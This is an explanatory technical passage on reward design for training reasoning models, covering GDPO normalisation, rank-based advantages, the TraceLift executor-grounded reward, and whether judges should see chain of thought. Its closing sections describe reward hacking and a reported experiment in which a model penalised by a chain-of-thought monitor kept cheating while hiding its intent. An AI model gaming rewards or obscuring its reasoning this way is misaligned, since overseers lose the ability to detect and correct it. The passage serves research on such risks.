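When a reward has several parts, the one with the widest spread can dominate the total. Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO) addresses this by normalising each part within the group before adding the parts together. It then rescales the totals across the batch, which doesn't change their order.

In the following example, a judge that favours padding gives scores from 0 to 9, and a correctness check gives 1 or 0.

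| Rollout | Correctness | Judge score | Advantage if added first | Total if normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, brief | 1 | 4 | −1.34 | −0.41 |
| Correct, fuller | 1 | 6 | +0.45 | +1.00 |
| Wrong, padded | 0 | 8 | +1.34 | +0.41 |
| Wrong, brief | 0 | 6 | −0.45 | −1.00 |

Adding the rewards before normalising them reinforces the padded wrong answer most strongly of the four. Normalising them separately gives correctness more influence and ranks the fuller correct answer highest. But the padded wrong answer still ranks above the brief correct one, because the judge is still biased.

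Normalising the rewards separately can even amplify a small bias. For example, the judge might instead give the padded wrong answer 0.52 and the other three 0.50. If the developer adds the rewards first, this 0.02 difference is negligible next to correctness, and the padded answer's advantage is about −0.98. If the developer normalises them first, the judge's part alone gives the padded answer +1.73, for a total of +0.73, while each correct answer gets only +0.42. A developer who uses GDPO should therefore give the judge's part a lower weight, or set it to zero in groups where the judge's scores hardly vary.

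#### Using ranks

Ranking the rollouts by score before computing advantages corrects a distorted scale but doesn't correct a biased order. It also separates nearly equal scores as widely as very different ones. Treating scores within a small tolerance as ties reduces this problem. If four answers score 8.97, 8.97, 8.97 and 8.99, a tolerance of 0.05 makes them all equal, so training on this group doesn't favour the fourth. However, the tolerance also removes some small but real differences in quality, and any bias larger than the tolerance remains.

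#### Rewarding reasoning that helps another model

The remedies so far take the judge's opinion of the reasoning and limit its influence. Han and colleagues test whether the reasoning is useful. In their method, TraceLift, the policy writes only the reasoning. A second model, called the executor, which training doesn't change, reads the problem and the reasoning and produces the final answer or program. The reward is

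$$r = 0.5\,V + 0.5\,J\,u.$$

$V$ is 1 if the executor's result passes the check and 0 if not. $J$ is the reasoning-quality score from a trained reward model. The uplift $u$ is the executor's success rate with the reasoning minus its success rate without it, each estimated from three attempts.

Suppose the executor solves a problem in one of three attempts on its own. Reasoning that raises this to three of three has an uplift of 0.67, so a quality score of 0.9 adds 0.30 to the reward. Polished reasoning that doesn't change the success rate adds nothing. If the reasoning misleads the executor and all three attempts fail, a quality score of 0.9 subtracts 0.15, while a score of 0.3 subtracts only 0.05. Harmful reasoning therefore receives a larger penalty when it is attractive.

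Han and colleagues trained the reward model on 6,000 sets of reasoning, each containing a good version and several with planted flaws, including irrelevant verbosity and errors in logic or arithmetic. They then trained policies from three model families with GRPO and compared TraceLift with a reward based only on whether the executor succeeded. With TraceLift, average accuracy rose by 2.0 to 2.6 points on code and 0.8 to 4.5 points on mathematics.

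The comparison most relevant to judge bias omits the uplift and rewards the quality score directly. On code, a Qwen2.5-7B policy trained this way averaged 51.6%, compared with 52.3% for the success-only reward and 54.9% for TraceLift. Rewarding the quality score therefore didn't help on average unless the reward also depended on whether the executor could use the reasoning. The score came from a specially trained reward model, so a prompted judge might do better or worse.

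Near the end of training, reasoning averaged 136 tokens with TraceLift and 166 with the success-only reward, so longer reasoning doesn't explain TraceLift's gain. The size of the gain is less certain because it depends on how many attempts are used to estimate uplift. With five attempts instead of three, TraceLift's average score on code fell to 53.2%, only 0.9 points above the success-only reward.

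The method also needs many more generations. For a group of eight, measuring uplift takes 24 attempts with the reasoning and three without it. It requires a reliable check on the final result, and it measures only how useful the reasoning is to one particular executor. In mathematics, a policy might also raise the executor's success rate by stating the answer outright, even if its reasoning is poor.

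### Should the judge see the reasoning at all?

A developer can avoid rewarding persuasive reasoning by showing the judge only the final answer. The judge then can't give credit for words like "therefore", a confident tone or a long derivation in the hidden reasoning. But it also can't reward a sound method or detect when two errors cancelled out to give a correct answer.

Whether hiding the reasoning makes a judge more accurate depends on how strong the judge is. Tu and colleagues' comparison suggests that it would keep a weak judge from being misled but deprive a strong one of useful evidence.

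Hiding a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) from the grader can also help developers monitor the model. They read the chain of thought for signs that the model is cheating or pursuing something it shouldn't. If a grader rewards reasoning that looks good, the model can learn to write such reasoning whatever it is doing, which makes the chain of thought less useful as a warning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) states that the company's automated graders do not see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning.

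In an OpenAI experiment, Baker and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model on coding tasks and penalised it when a monitor found signs of cheating in its chain of thought. Under strong optimisation, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention in its reasoning. This is indirect evidence about a judge that grades reasoning for quality, because the penalty targeted suspicious content rather than poor style. But both kinds of reward create an incentive for the model to change its written reasoning without changing its behaviour.

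Hiding the reasoning from the judge removes only the direct pressure on it. A GRPO update normally reinforces the whole rollout, including the reasoning that came before a high-scoring answer. A reasoning habit can still spread if it often accompanies good answers, or if the policy carries over into its reasoning a style that the judge rewards in the visible part.

Executor-grounded rewards have the same problem because they also reward the reasoning itself, though for being useful rather than for looking good. As a compromise, the policy could write a separate explanation after its private reasoning, and the judge could grade only the explanation. The explanation could still become too long and too persuasive, and it might not describe how the policy reached its answer, but the developer would have a chain of thought that no grader had directly rewarded.
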